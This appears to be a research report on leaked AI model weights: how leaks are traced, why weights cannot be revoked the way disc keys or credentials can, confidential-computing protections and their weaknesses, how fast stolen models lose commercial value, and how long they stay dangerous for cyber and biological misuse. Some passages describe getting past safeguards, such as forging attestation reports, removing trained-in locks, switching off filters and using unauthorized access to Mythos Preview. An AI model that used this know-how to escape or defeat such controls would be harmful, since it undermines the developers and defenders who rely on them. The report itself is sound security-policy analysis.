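Tracing works best against people who have something to lose and whose copy differs from everyone else's, such as a customer with early access or a cloud company that stores the weights. Staff are harder to trace if they all work from the same stored copy, but a developer can have its systems add a new mark whenever a copy leaves the protected environment. An employee who knows this has a strong reason not to upload the model. However, the mark identifies only the copy. If a hacker takes the weights through an employee's account, the copy carries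 that employee's mark, so the developer would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

A business that sells public access to a leaked model has to answer questions from strangers, who may include the developer. If the answers match those of the developer's own model, the developer can complain to the company that hosts the service or sue the seller. This makes it risky to build a large business on leaked weights, at least in countries whose courts would act. A seller can still operate elsewhere, or offer the model only to customers it trusts.

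When a spy agency runs stolen weights on its own network, the developer has no file to compare with its own and no service to query. The same is true when a criminal gang runs them on a private server or a company secretly uses them to train a different model. These groups face almost no risk of being traced unless their copy also leaks.

When tracing succeeds, the developer learns whose model it is and perhaps who leaked it, but the leaked copies keep working.

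## Replacing keys, patching code and the lack of a remedy for weights

The owner of a leaked key can sometimes revoke it by changing the systems that accept it. This makes every copy useless without the owner having to find any of them. The owner of leaked source code can do something similar by patching the program. A developer whose model weights leak has nothing comparable to change.

### How AACS shuts out a leaked key

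The designers of AACS, the encryption scheme for high-definition discs, expected leaks. Every player contains a set of secret device keys, and every disc carries a Media Key Block, which holds encrypted copies of another key, the media key. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key, which decrypts the media key. It then uses the media key to obtain the key for the film. AACS LA, the body that licenses the scheme, can issue a new block that a particular player cannot decrypt.

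AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) explains how a short block can exclude one player among about two billion. The scheme arranges its keys in a tree, with one "leaf key" at the bottom for each player. A player can calculate every other player's leaf key but not its own. If AACS LA wants to exclude the fifth of eight players, it encrypts the media key with the fifth player's leaf key. Only the other seven can calculate that leaf key and decrypt the media key.

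A key higher up the tree excludes a whole group of neighbouring players. Excluding scattered players takes an average of 1.28 encryptions per player, at 16 bytes each, so excluding a thousand of them adds only about 20 KB to a disc.

A new block protects only the discs that carry it. Nobody can change the block on a disc already sold, so a leaked key still opens old discs.

### How long the replacement lasted

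On 11 February 2007 a hobbyist known as Arnezami published the processing key that later appeared on T-shirts. Such a key would normally decrypt only a few discs. But according to Princeton CITP, a research centre that followed the scheme, this one could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale because of an oddity in how AACS LA had chosen the keys.

In April, AACS LA announced that it had expired the keys of the software players that hackers had attacked. Owners could get new keys through an online update. Discs that blocked the old keys took longer, partly because manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before AACS LA blacklisted their keys. The first of these discs were due to go on sale on 22 May, 100 days after Arnezami's post.

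Customers who got those discs early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. However, Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that by 17 May the Antiguan company SlySoft had updated its copying program to handle them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA blacklisted the others. On 23 May an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on the centre's blog.

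Later rounds varied in length. In August 2008, a new block and a way around it appeared on the same day, but the processing key for the block introduced around the start of September did not become public until the following March.

Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) estimated what revocation was worth to the film studios. It assumed that hackers break a new player every *C* days on average, and that the extra revenue from protecting a disc declines exponentially after release over a typical period of *L* days. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly this share of the revenue:

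*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

The centre guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months. If *C* were three weeks and *L* three months, the studios would keep about 19%. One reader objected that the best-selling DVDs left the charts within about five weeks, so *L* might be only three weeks, which would raise the share to 50%. Revocation therefore had some value even though hackers kept defeating it, because each new key gave the studios time to sell new discs.

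### DVDs and online credentials

The older DVD system also allowed studios to drop a leaked key. Touretzky (2001) explained in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* that each DVD stored its disc key 409 times, each time encrypted with a different player key. DeCSS, the program that made DVD copying famous in 1999, relied on the key of a software player called Xing. The studios stopped using that key on new discs, so neither DeCSS nor the Xing player could open them.

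This was more than a temporary setback for the studios because the encryption itself was weak. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that design flaws cut the search for a 40-bit DVD key from about a trillion possibilities to roughly 34 million steps. A home computer of the time could recover a disc key in less than 18 seconds without any player key, so dropping leaked keys no longer helped. The studios also could not switch to stronger encryption without making new discs unplayable on players people already owned.

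Online credentials are much easier to replace because the owner's server checks them every time someone uses them. When the server stops accepting an API key, every copy fails at once, including copies the owner doesn't know about. GitHub (2024) announced that it would search public repositories for keys to Anthropic's models and send any it found to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the user.

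Many owners nevertheless leave leaked credentials active. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that 64% of the working ones it detected in 2022 still worked four years later. It blames the risk of outages, since replacing a password can break any program that still uses the old one.

### Repairs after a source code leak

A company can make leaked source code less useful to people who have read it, even though it can't make them forget it. The network equipment company F5 had to do this in 2025, after hackers working for a state stole part of the source code for its BIG-IP products and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes the US government's warning that the stolen code could give the hackers a technical advantage.

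When F5 disclosed the theft in October, it released fixes for 27 high-severity flaws, 16 of medium severity and one of low severity, according to heise online's *Data theft at network provider F5*. F5 also replaced its code-signing certificates, which customers' machines use to check that an update really comes from F5. Otherwise, hackers who had stolen the signing keys could have passed off malicious software as an official update. The Stack reported that F5 had changed its credentials too and knew of no attacks using its undisclosed flaws.

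Once a customer installs a fix, the hackers can no longer use that flaw against that customer. But F5 could fix only the flaws it knew about, and the hackers can keep searching the stolen code for others. F5 also depends on customers to install the updates. *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (F5, 2025) acknowledged how disruptive the incident had been for them. The hackers had also taken details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems, and only those customers could change their settings.

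Patching code does not stop others from using a copied idea or offering a rival product. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic withdrew the affected version, according to the security company Trend Micro, but this did not affect the rewrites that other programmers had begun.

### Why nobody can revoke weights

Revoking a leaked secret works when the people who have it still need something its owner controls. Someone with a disc key needs new discs, and someone with an API key needs the developer's server. Someone with leaked weights needs only hardware and an inference engine, and can get both without the developer.

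Leaked weights therefore resemble a decrypted film more than a decryption key. In January 2007 somebody put a decrypted copy of the film *Serenity* on a private torrent site. Anyone who downloaded it could play it without a key, so the new discs released in May did not affect that copy.

Updating the model does not fix leaked copies either. If a developer finds that users can trick its model into giving dangerous instructions, it can train the model further and replace the version on its servers, but leaked copies will still have the weakness. If the developer retires the model, leaked copies may be the only ones still running.

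A developer also cannot build a reliable expiry date into weights. A program can check the date before it runs, but weights are only numbers, so the inference engine would have to do the check. Users could switch to an engine without it. The developer could instead train the model to work properly only after receiving a secret phrase, but further training could probably remove that behaviour, just as it can weaken refusals.

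The closest equivalent to a new Media Key Block would be a new generation of AI chips that blocked blacklisted models from running. People could still run those models on the millions of AI chips already in use, much as the old key could still decrypt old discs. The new chips would also have to identify a model after someone had rounded its weights, merged it with another model or trained it further, which is difficult even for an investigator with the original weights.

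After a leak, a developer can still replace any passwords stolen with the weights, and it can warn the owners of systems that the model might help attack so that they can repair those systems. These steps reduce the damage but don't disable any copies of the model.

### Leaked access to Mythos Preview

Nobody is known to have taken the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which news reports in April 2026 described as leaked. Anthropic had offered the model to about 40 organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a small group in a private Discord chat got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

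The group was reportedly still using the model on 23 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The technology site VKTR said Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had ended the access. This was probably the incident with the data-labelling contractors. If so, Anthropic ended the access, but only after roughly two weeks.

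Two weeks of access can do harm, especially with a model that is good at finding security flaws, but Anthropic limited the harm by closing the route. The group could keep the answers it had already received but could not ask the model anything else. Anthropic could also check its logs to see what the group had asked.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get access to Mythos, China must already have access too. This was a guess about access to the model, not possession of its weights. A state using Mythos through a contractor's account would lose the model when Anthropic closed the account, though it could keep the model's answers and train another model on them. A state that had the weights could keep running Mythos after the account was closed.

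Lindner also pointed out that thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A developer can take that risk with access because it can correct a mistake later. If it gave those people the weights instead, all of them would have to keep the files safe for as long as the model mattered.

### Encrypting weights before they leak

A developer could make revocation possible by ensuring that unencrypted weights never leave protected hardware. In May 2024 OpenAI proposed AI chips with individual cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. Chip companies call the general approach confidential computing. In a typical design:

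1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server.
2. A protected machine sends that server a report on the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. The server checks the report. If it approves the machine and the software, it sends the key in a form that only that machine can read.
4. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

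A thief who copies the encrypted files gets a terabyte of data that looks random. When the developer discovers the theft, it can encrypt its own files with a new key and destroy the old one. If the thief has not already obtained the old key, every stolen copy becomes permanently useless.

The weights are then only as safe as a key of about 32 bytes, and a cap on outgoing data barely delays the theft of something that small. The cap still slows the theft of the files, which the thief also needs.

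Experience with films gives some reason for doubt. Schneier on Security's *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) argued that a computer must decrypt a film to show it, so a skilled hacker can always capture either the key or the decrypted film, though it allowed that the scheme could work on secure hardware. Weights are easier to protect from such capture because a developer can keep its chips in guarded data centres, while a film company has to put players in millions of homes. A model's users also need only its answers, whereas a film has to leave the player for anyone to watch it.

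Much of the hardware already exists. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its main AI chips since the H100, and large cloud companies rent out machines that use it. But developers also train and test their models and round the weights, and an intruder can look for unencrypted weights on any machine that does this work without the same protection. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that no frontier developer could reliably stop the most sophisticated state attackers, which suggests that important gaps remain.

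The protected machines also have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secrets that Intel processors use to sign their reports. With such a secret, an attacker can forge a report and get the key server to accept an unprotected machine as safe. On an AMD machine, the researchers extracted private keys from a program running in protected memory. The attack requires physical access to a server, which guards can make difficult. But if the key server does not also check where a machine is and who owns it, an attacker may need to open only one suitable machine, which could be their own.

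Another proposal is to alter the weights so that they give correct results only on approved chips. In a simple version, the developer reverses the signs of some rows in each table of weights *W*. If *D* is the secret list of +1s and −1s that records which rows it reversed, the published file contains *W*′ = *DW*, and an approved chip restores the correct output by applying *D* again:

*y* = *f*(*DW*′*x*) = *f*(*Wx*)

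Researchers have tested related schemes on small networks. A table with 4,096 rows has 2^4096 possible lists of signs, so nobody could try them all. A holder might not need to, because measuring the model's loss can show whether a partial guess is an improvement, and further training may repair the rest. Anyone who extracts the signs, *D*, from one approved chip can calculate the original weights, *W* = *DW*′, once and save them as an ordinary file.

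Encrypted weights have the same limitation. An attacker who extracts the decrypted weights from one machine can publish them in a format that any suitable inference engine can read. People who download that file don't need to contact the key server or use an approved chip, so the developer can't stop them by destroying its keys.

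## How fast stolen weights lose commercial value

A leaked copy of a model keeps working, but its market value falls as other models improve. Customers pay for a model when it does something they can't get elsewhere at the same price, so the most a seller can charge is roughly:

highest price = price of the best substitute + value of the extra ability to the customer

A thief selling access to a stolen model competes with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens. If a customer would pay $10 more per million tokens for a better stolen model, the thief can charge up to $14.40, minus any discount the customer wants for dealing with a thief. That limit falls when substitutes get cheaper or better.

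The best models don't stay best for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 points by June 2026, and Fable 5.1 at least 337 by the start of September. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368. Someone who stole Fable 5 in June would have seen Anthropic surpass it twice in six months.

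### Prices for the same ability

Epoch AI tracked the price of matching scores that leading models had achieved on six tests. At its release in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of graduate-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen more than 300-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI's trend line through six such models shows the price falling 40-fold per year.

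The price of other levels of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest falls came late in the period Epoch AI studied (April 2023 to March 2025) and may not have continued.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure, a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 on a harder competition. The cost of an answer can fall more slowly than the price of a token because newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer.

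Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed no clear decline, which Du attributed to the high price of models that reason at length. So developers can keep charging a lot for the best current model, but a stolen model soon drops out of the flagship class.

These results are easier to compare as halving times:

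months to halve = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly fall)

| What the price is for | Yearly fall | Months to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range models (Du) | 1.6 times | 19 |
| Economy models (Du) | 1.9 times | 13 |
| A fixed level of ability (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 times | 3.6 to 5.2 |
| GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40 times | 2.3 |
| The fastest-falling level of ability (Epoch AI) | 900 times | 1.2 |

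The figures for a fixed level of ability matter more to a thief, because a stolen model's ability stays the same unless someone trains it further.

### When open-weight models catch up

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the release of the first public closed model to score at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the delay had grown to 93 days. Four other flagship open models released since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

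The four-month average delay mentioned earlier is Epoch AI's figure for the first five months of 2026. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When it instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

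CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported in May that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. For GLM-5.2, which came out in June, the estimated gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

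The estimates may disagree partly because the gap between models varies by test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 on a public set of software repairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private test that requires rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the longer estimates are probably closer to what a paying customer would notice.

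How long open-weight models take to catch up also depends on the kind of task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay for hacking and computer security than Epoch AI's average for general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the cyber delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A stolen model that is unusually good at cyber tasks could therefore hold its price with customers who need that ability after most others have lost interest.

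Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had mixed results of this kind in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking while costing 40% less. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

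Models with equal scores may still differ in value to customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. It also judges that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

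All these delays give the age of closed models that open ones have just matched, but a thief wants to know how long an open model will take to match the one stolen today. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of the best open model, and nobody yet knew how long that lead would last. The delay has changed a good deal before. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

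### An assumed half-life

A simple way to describe the loss of value is to suppose that it halves at regular intervals. If *V*₀ is the starting value, *t* the time since the theft and *h* the half-life:

*V* = *V*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If stolen weights lost half their commercial value every six months, weights worth $80 million at first would be worth $40 million after six months, $20 million after twelve and $10 million after eighteen. The six-month half-life is assumed. Nobody has measured one for stolen frontier weights, because no public record of sales exists.

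The delay between closed and open models can be used to check an assumed half-life, though it is not a half-life either. The table shows how much of their value stolen weights would keep under the assumed half-life when an open model catches up.

| Estimate of the delay | Length | Value left if *h* is six months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | 70% |
| Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 63% |
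| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 50% |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | 8 months | 40% |

Customers seem very unlikely to still pay a thief 40% to 70% of the original price when they could legally get an equally good model. The true half-life for weights sold openly is probably well under six months. If only a tenth of the value remained after a six-month delay, the half-life would be 6 ÷ log₂ 10, or about 1.8 months, and a thousandth would remain after eighteen months.

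The shorter the half-life, the larger the share of potential profit a thief loses by starting late. Suppose stolen weights could earn a thief $1 million a month in profit at first, and that this rate then falls according to the formula. The total profit over all time is the starting rate multiplied by *h* ÷ ln 2, or about $8.7 million with a half-life of six months and $2.6 million with one of 1.8 months. If finding hardware and customers takes three months, the thief loses 29% of the first total and about two thirds of the second. In practice, the value would fall in steps, whenever a competitor releases a model or cuts its prices.

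### Selling access openly

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that a thief would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. Developers such as OpenAI have more chips and spread their costs over more customers, so a state like Russia could not match their prices and would attract few buyers.

For at least the first months after a theft, a thief might be able to charge less than the model's developer. Based on the hardware section's estimates of agents per rack, a busy service could run a trillion-weight model for between $0.50 and $19 per million tokens, depending on how much text each customer sends. Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5. It does not publish the model's size, but if the model has no more than a trillion weights, a thief with enough chips could undercut Anthropic and still cover the cost of hardware, having paid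 nothing for training. Anthropic could respond by lowering its price.

The thief's advantage would also shrink over time. Ord, cited earlier on the cost of thinking longer, expects running costs to remain a burden, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Customers would expect the price of a stolen model to fall too, but its seller would still be running the old model. If chips halve in cost only every two and a half years, the seller's costs fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while the market price falls by a factor of 5 to 10. A service that initially charged ten times its costs would stop covering them after 14 to 21 months.

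A thief would find it harder to attract customers than to cover costs, because the businesses that spend most on AI have the most to lose by sending their data to a thief. Banerjee also notes that a developer could easily recognise its own model in a public service, which would expose the seller to legal action. So Banerjee's conclusion seems right for most countries, though more because of law and trust than price.

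### Where a thief might do better

Banerjee allows an exception for a stolen, unreleased model that offers more ability for the money than anything on sale, because nobody else could sell the same thing. Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and winning on price, but concedes that corporate bureaucracy might slow it down. A stronger objection is that the developer may have held the model back as too dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and couldn't release it to undercut a thief without abandoning that reason.

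An unreleased model should also keep its lead for longer. The published delays start from the day a closed model goes on sale. If a thief takes a model three months before its release and open models catch up four months after release, the thief has seven months before a free model matches it.

A thief might also have a home market that the original developer doesn't serve. Many people in China used the leaked NovelAI model in 2022, when foreign image services were hard to use there. This exception is weaker for language models in 2026, because Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models and anyone there can use them. The market is also smaller. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. That is probably still billions of dollars a year, so a stolen model that was clearly better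 than the local ones could be worth having, especially if the Chinese authorities did not enforce a foreign company's claims.

Using the model inside another product would attract less attention. A company could run stolen weights in a customer-service tool or an office program without its users learning which model answers them. The company would save the money it would otherwise spend on access. At $50 per million tokens, a company that uses a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000. Renting a server for its own copy costs $20,000 to $37,000 a month, so the saving would hardly justify the risk of a lawsuit. At a hundred billion tokens a month, the bill would be $5 million, and running a stolen copy might save most of it. But GLM-5.2 would process the same number of tokens for about $440,000 without any legal risk, so the stolen model is worth using only for tasks that GLM-5.2 can't do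 well enough.

The thief could instead sell the files. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for them but doubts they would be worth that price while open models are only a few months behind. The only likely buyer would be a country trying to develop leading AI. A buyer also couldn't be sure of getting the only copy, since the thief could keep one and sell it again. If news of a sale got out, it would alert the developer.

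### What a rival developer can keep

Another AI company may gain most from what it can learn from the weights before they go out of date. Banerjee thinks they would reveal the model's design but little about how the developer trained it. A model trained on its developer's internal documents would be an exception, since it might repeat trade secrets when asked. A commenter on the post doubted that this would work well, since current models don't reveal how their developers trained them, but thought a thief might work out some of the training data.

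The rival can also use the stolen model to train its own by distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation transfers abilities without the safeguards, and that foreign rivals can use it to speed up their development. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have an interest in the matter. Distillation is a standard technique, and a rival can also use it without stealing the weights, by paying for access to the model.

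Training a new model to imitate an existing one works better with the existing model's weights than with paid access. A paying customer usually sees only the token the model chose at each step. Someone with the weights also sees the probability of every other token, which can mean more than 100,000 numbers per step instead of one, and can train the new model to match them all. The new model keeps what it learned even if the stolen one is obsolete a few months later.

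Banerjee sees the most value in a model that speeds up AI research and that its developer uses only internally, such as a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. A year-long project would then take about ten weeks. A thief who already had a model that tripled the speed would gain less, since the project would have taken four months anyway. But the finished research, like a model trained on stolen answers, would keep its value after the weights had lost theirs. A rival developer therefore has a better commercial reason to steal weights than someone who wants to sell access to them, and can profit without showing the model to the public.

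### How keys and source code age

Newer keys don't reduce the value of an old disc key. The AACS key from 2007 still decrypts the discs of that year, so it remains useful for as long as people want to play or copy them, although the films earn less as they age.

Leaked source code becomes outdated as its owner changes the product. If a company rewrites 2% of a program's lines each month, about 70% of a leaked copy still matches the product after eighteen months. Some parts lose their value much sooner. Rivals who read about unreleased features in the Claude Code leak had an advantage only until Anthropic launched or dropped those features. Other parts may stay in use for decades, as old components of operating systems often do.

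A competitor's release can make stolen weights lose their value even if the developer changes nothing. A leaked copy of an old program stays useful to people whose files or machines depend on it, but few people need one particular language model when a better one costs less.

### Why the owner may stop pursuing copies

As stolen weights lose value, some copies become less likely to spread. Criminals selling access have little reason to keep paying for servers once free models are as good, so public services based on the stolen weights would probably close without legal action. Copies that cost almost nothing to keep, such as those on private disks, would remain.

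The owner also has less reason to look for those copies as time passes. Suppose a leak initially costs a developer $1 million a month in lost sales, and that searching for copies, testing suspected services and paying lawyers costs $100,000 a month. If the loss halves every six months, it falls below the cost of the search after 20 months. If it halves every three months, this takes ten months. If the search finds only some of the copies, it stops being worth the money even sooner.

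The earlier leaks fit this pattern, though they are few and other factors also influenced how the companies responded. NovelAI's owner, which was selling the leaked model, was still sending copyright notices five weeks after the leak. Mistral, which considered the leaked model old, did not ask Hugging Face to remove it. The film studios had a reason to keep replacing AACS keys for years because each replacement protected new films, whereas a developer protects no sales by suppressing copies of a model it no longer sells.

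A developer could have reasons to keep searching for stolen weights after they lose commercial value. Its next model may share much of the old one's design, which it would still want to hide from rivals. It may also want to deter other thieves, or to protect its reputation if someone uses the stolen model to commit a crime. But these motives depend on the company's plans and finances, not on how much harm the old model can still do, and if the company fails, there may be nobody left to act on them. If the model remains dangerous after its owner has lost interest, a government would probably have to take over the search or require the owner to continue it.

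## How long leaked weights stay dangerous

Customers stop paying for a stolen model when something better costs less, but an attacker can keep using it as long as it is good enough for the job. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network today, it can still do so next year, after several better models have come out, unless the hospital has repaired its systems in the meantime.

### Absolute and marginal hazard

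The absolute hazard of a leaked model is all the harm that people could do with it. Its marginal hazard is the part they could not do without the leak:

marginal hazard = harm possible with the leaked model − harm possible with free tools alone

Free tools include open-weight models, so marginal hazard can fall to zero while absolute hazard stays the same. Suppose that the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In late August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it had trained to find security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the two models for Anthropic. In one test, the models tried to take full control of open-source programs in 100 separate tasks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, lists the scores, which give this picture of an imagined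 leak:

| Date | Leaked Mythos Preview | Best open model tested | Marginal hazard on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 6% | GLM-5.2, 0% | 6 points |
| Late August 2026 | 6% | GLM-5.3, 4% | 2 points |
| When an open model matches it | 6% | 6% | None |

Two tasks out of 100 is a very small difference. In a larger test, each model made 410 attempts to build a working attack on a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times. That is a gap of 1.5 percentage points, and two equally capable models would typically differ by more than 2 points by chance. On this measure, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, a leaked copy would have added almost nothing to what attackers could already do for free.

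Results differ on other tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models. Barry also found it six to seven months behind on a broader cyber index. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. A leaked model can therefore add no danger for one task and a lot for another.

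A free model that is easier to run can also replace a slightly better leaked one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 180 GB, about a third of what a trillion-weight model needs.

When a leaked model's marginal hazard reaches zero, the world is no safer, because attackers can do the same things with a freely available model. Suppressing copies of the leaked model therefore no longer protects anyone.

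A leaked model's marginal hazard falls only if somebody publishes equally capable weights, and that may not always happen. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, and Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*). If governments or developers stopped the release of models with a particular dangerous ability, a leaked model with that ability would keep its marginal hazard for much longer, and containing leaks would become more important.

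### Cyberattack and the speed of repair

Once an organisation repairs a flaw, no model can use that flaw against it. The danger from a given set of flaws therefore depends on how quickly people install repairs. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get repaired every *r* months, the share still open to attack after *t* months is:

share still vulnerable = 2^(−*t*/*r*)

After six months, 1.6% of the systems are still vulnerable if *r* is one month, and 71% are if *r* is twelve months. Web browsers update themselves, so their *r* is closer to one month. Factory controllers, medical equipment and old home routers are closer to twelve months, and some never get an update.

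Attackers can be quick too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes an experiment on the delay between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read its fixes before they reach Firefox's 200 million users, and a fix shows roughly where the flaw was. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could copy a file from any visitor's computer.

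GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a repair takes seven days to reach users, an attacker who needs two days has five days left to use the flaw, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow.

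Weekly updates closed each of these flaws, but the same model succeeded again against the next version. A leaked model can therefore stay dangerous longer than a leaked list of flaws, because people can repair everything on a list. A model stops being useful against a product only when the remaining flaws are too hard for it, which does happen. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed, but they warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed.

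Some software flaws go unfixed for decades because nobody finds them. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said its model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. It rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. A leaked model could find flaws like these long after the leak, unless defenders with an equally good model had looked first.

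Anthropic gave defenders that chance with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations in its access programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Someone must still write a repair for each flaw, and every user must install it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that, in the months after April, attackers would make more use of known flaws that many organisations had not repaired.

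### Biology

People, animals and crops can't download a fix the way computers can. The nearest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and in December Britain approved the first vaccine to complete large trials. That was extremely fast for a vaccine, but it took more than forty times as long as the week between browser updates, and billions of people then had to receive an injection.

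Other defences work against many diseases at once. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and governments can monitor sewage for new infections, store protective equipment and improve the air in public buildings. These measures take years to put in place, but they help no matter which model an attacker used.

A model's knowledge of biology ages more slowly than its knowledge of software. Within ten years, a company may replace most of the programs it uses today, but the biology of a dangerous virus will be largely the same. So a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon in 2026 could probably still do so in 2036. The model would supply only advice, so an attacker would still need materials, equipment and the skill to use them.

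Evidence on whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen is harder to get than evidence about hacking. Epoch AI could attack copies of Firefox without hurting anyone, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Evaluators instead use written questions and harmless laboratory exercises, which measure what the model knows better than what a person could do with it.

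Özcan and colleagues say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which had expert contributors from 30 countries, reflects broad agreement that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including with the creation of new pathogens. They also argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That absence is reasonable evidence about the safety of models people have had for some time, but a leaked frontier model might have an ability that none of those had.

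### Why safeguards do not bind whoever holds the weights

The developer's filters and account checks do not apply to someone running a leaked copy. Even if filters were supplied with the weights, the user could switch them off because they are separate programs.

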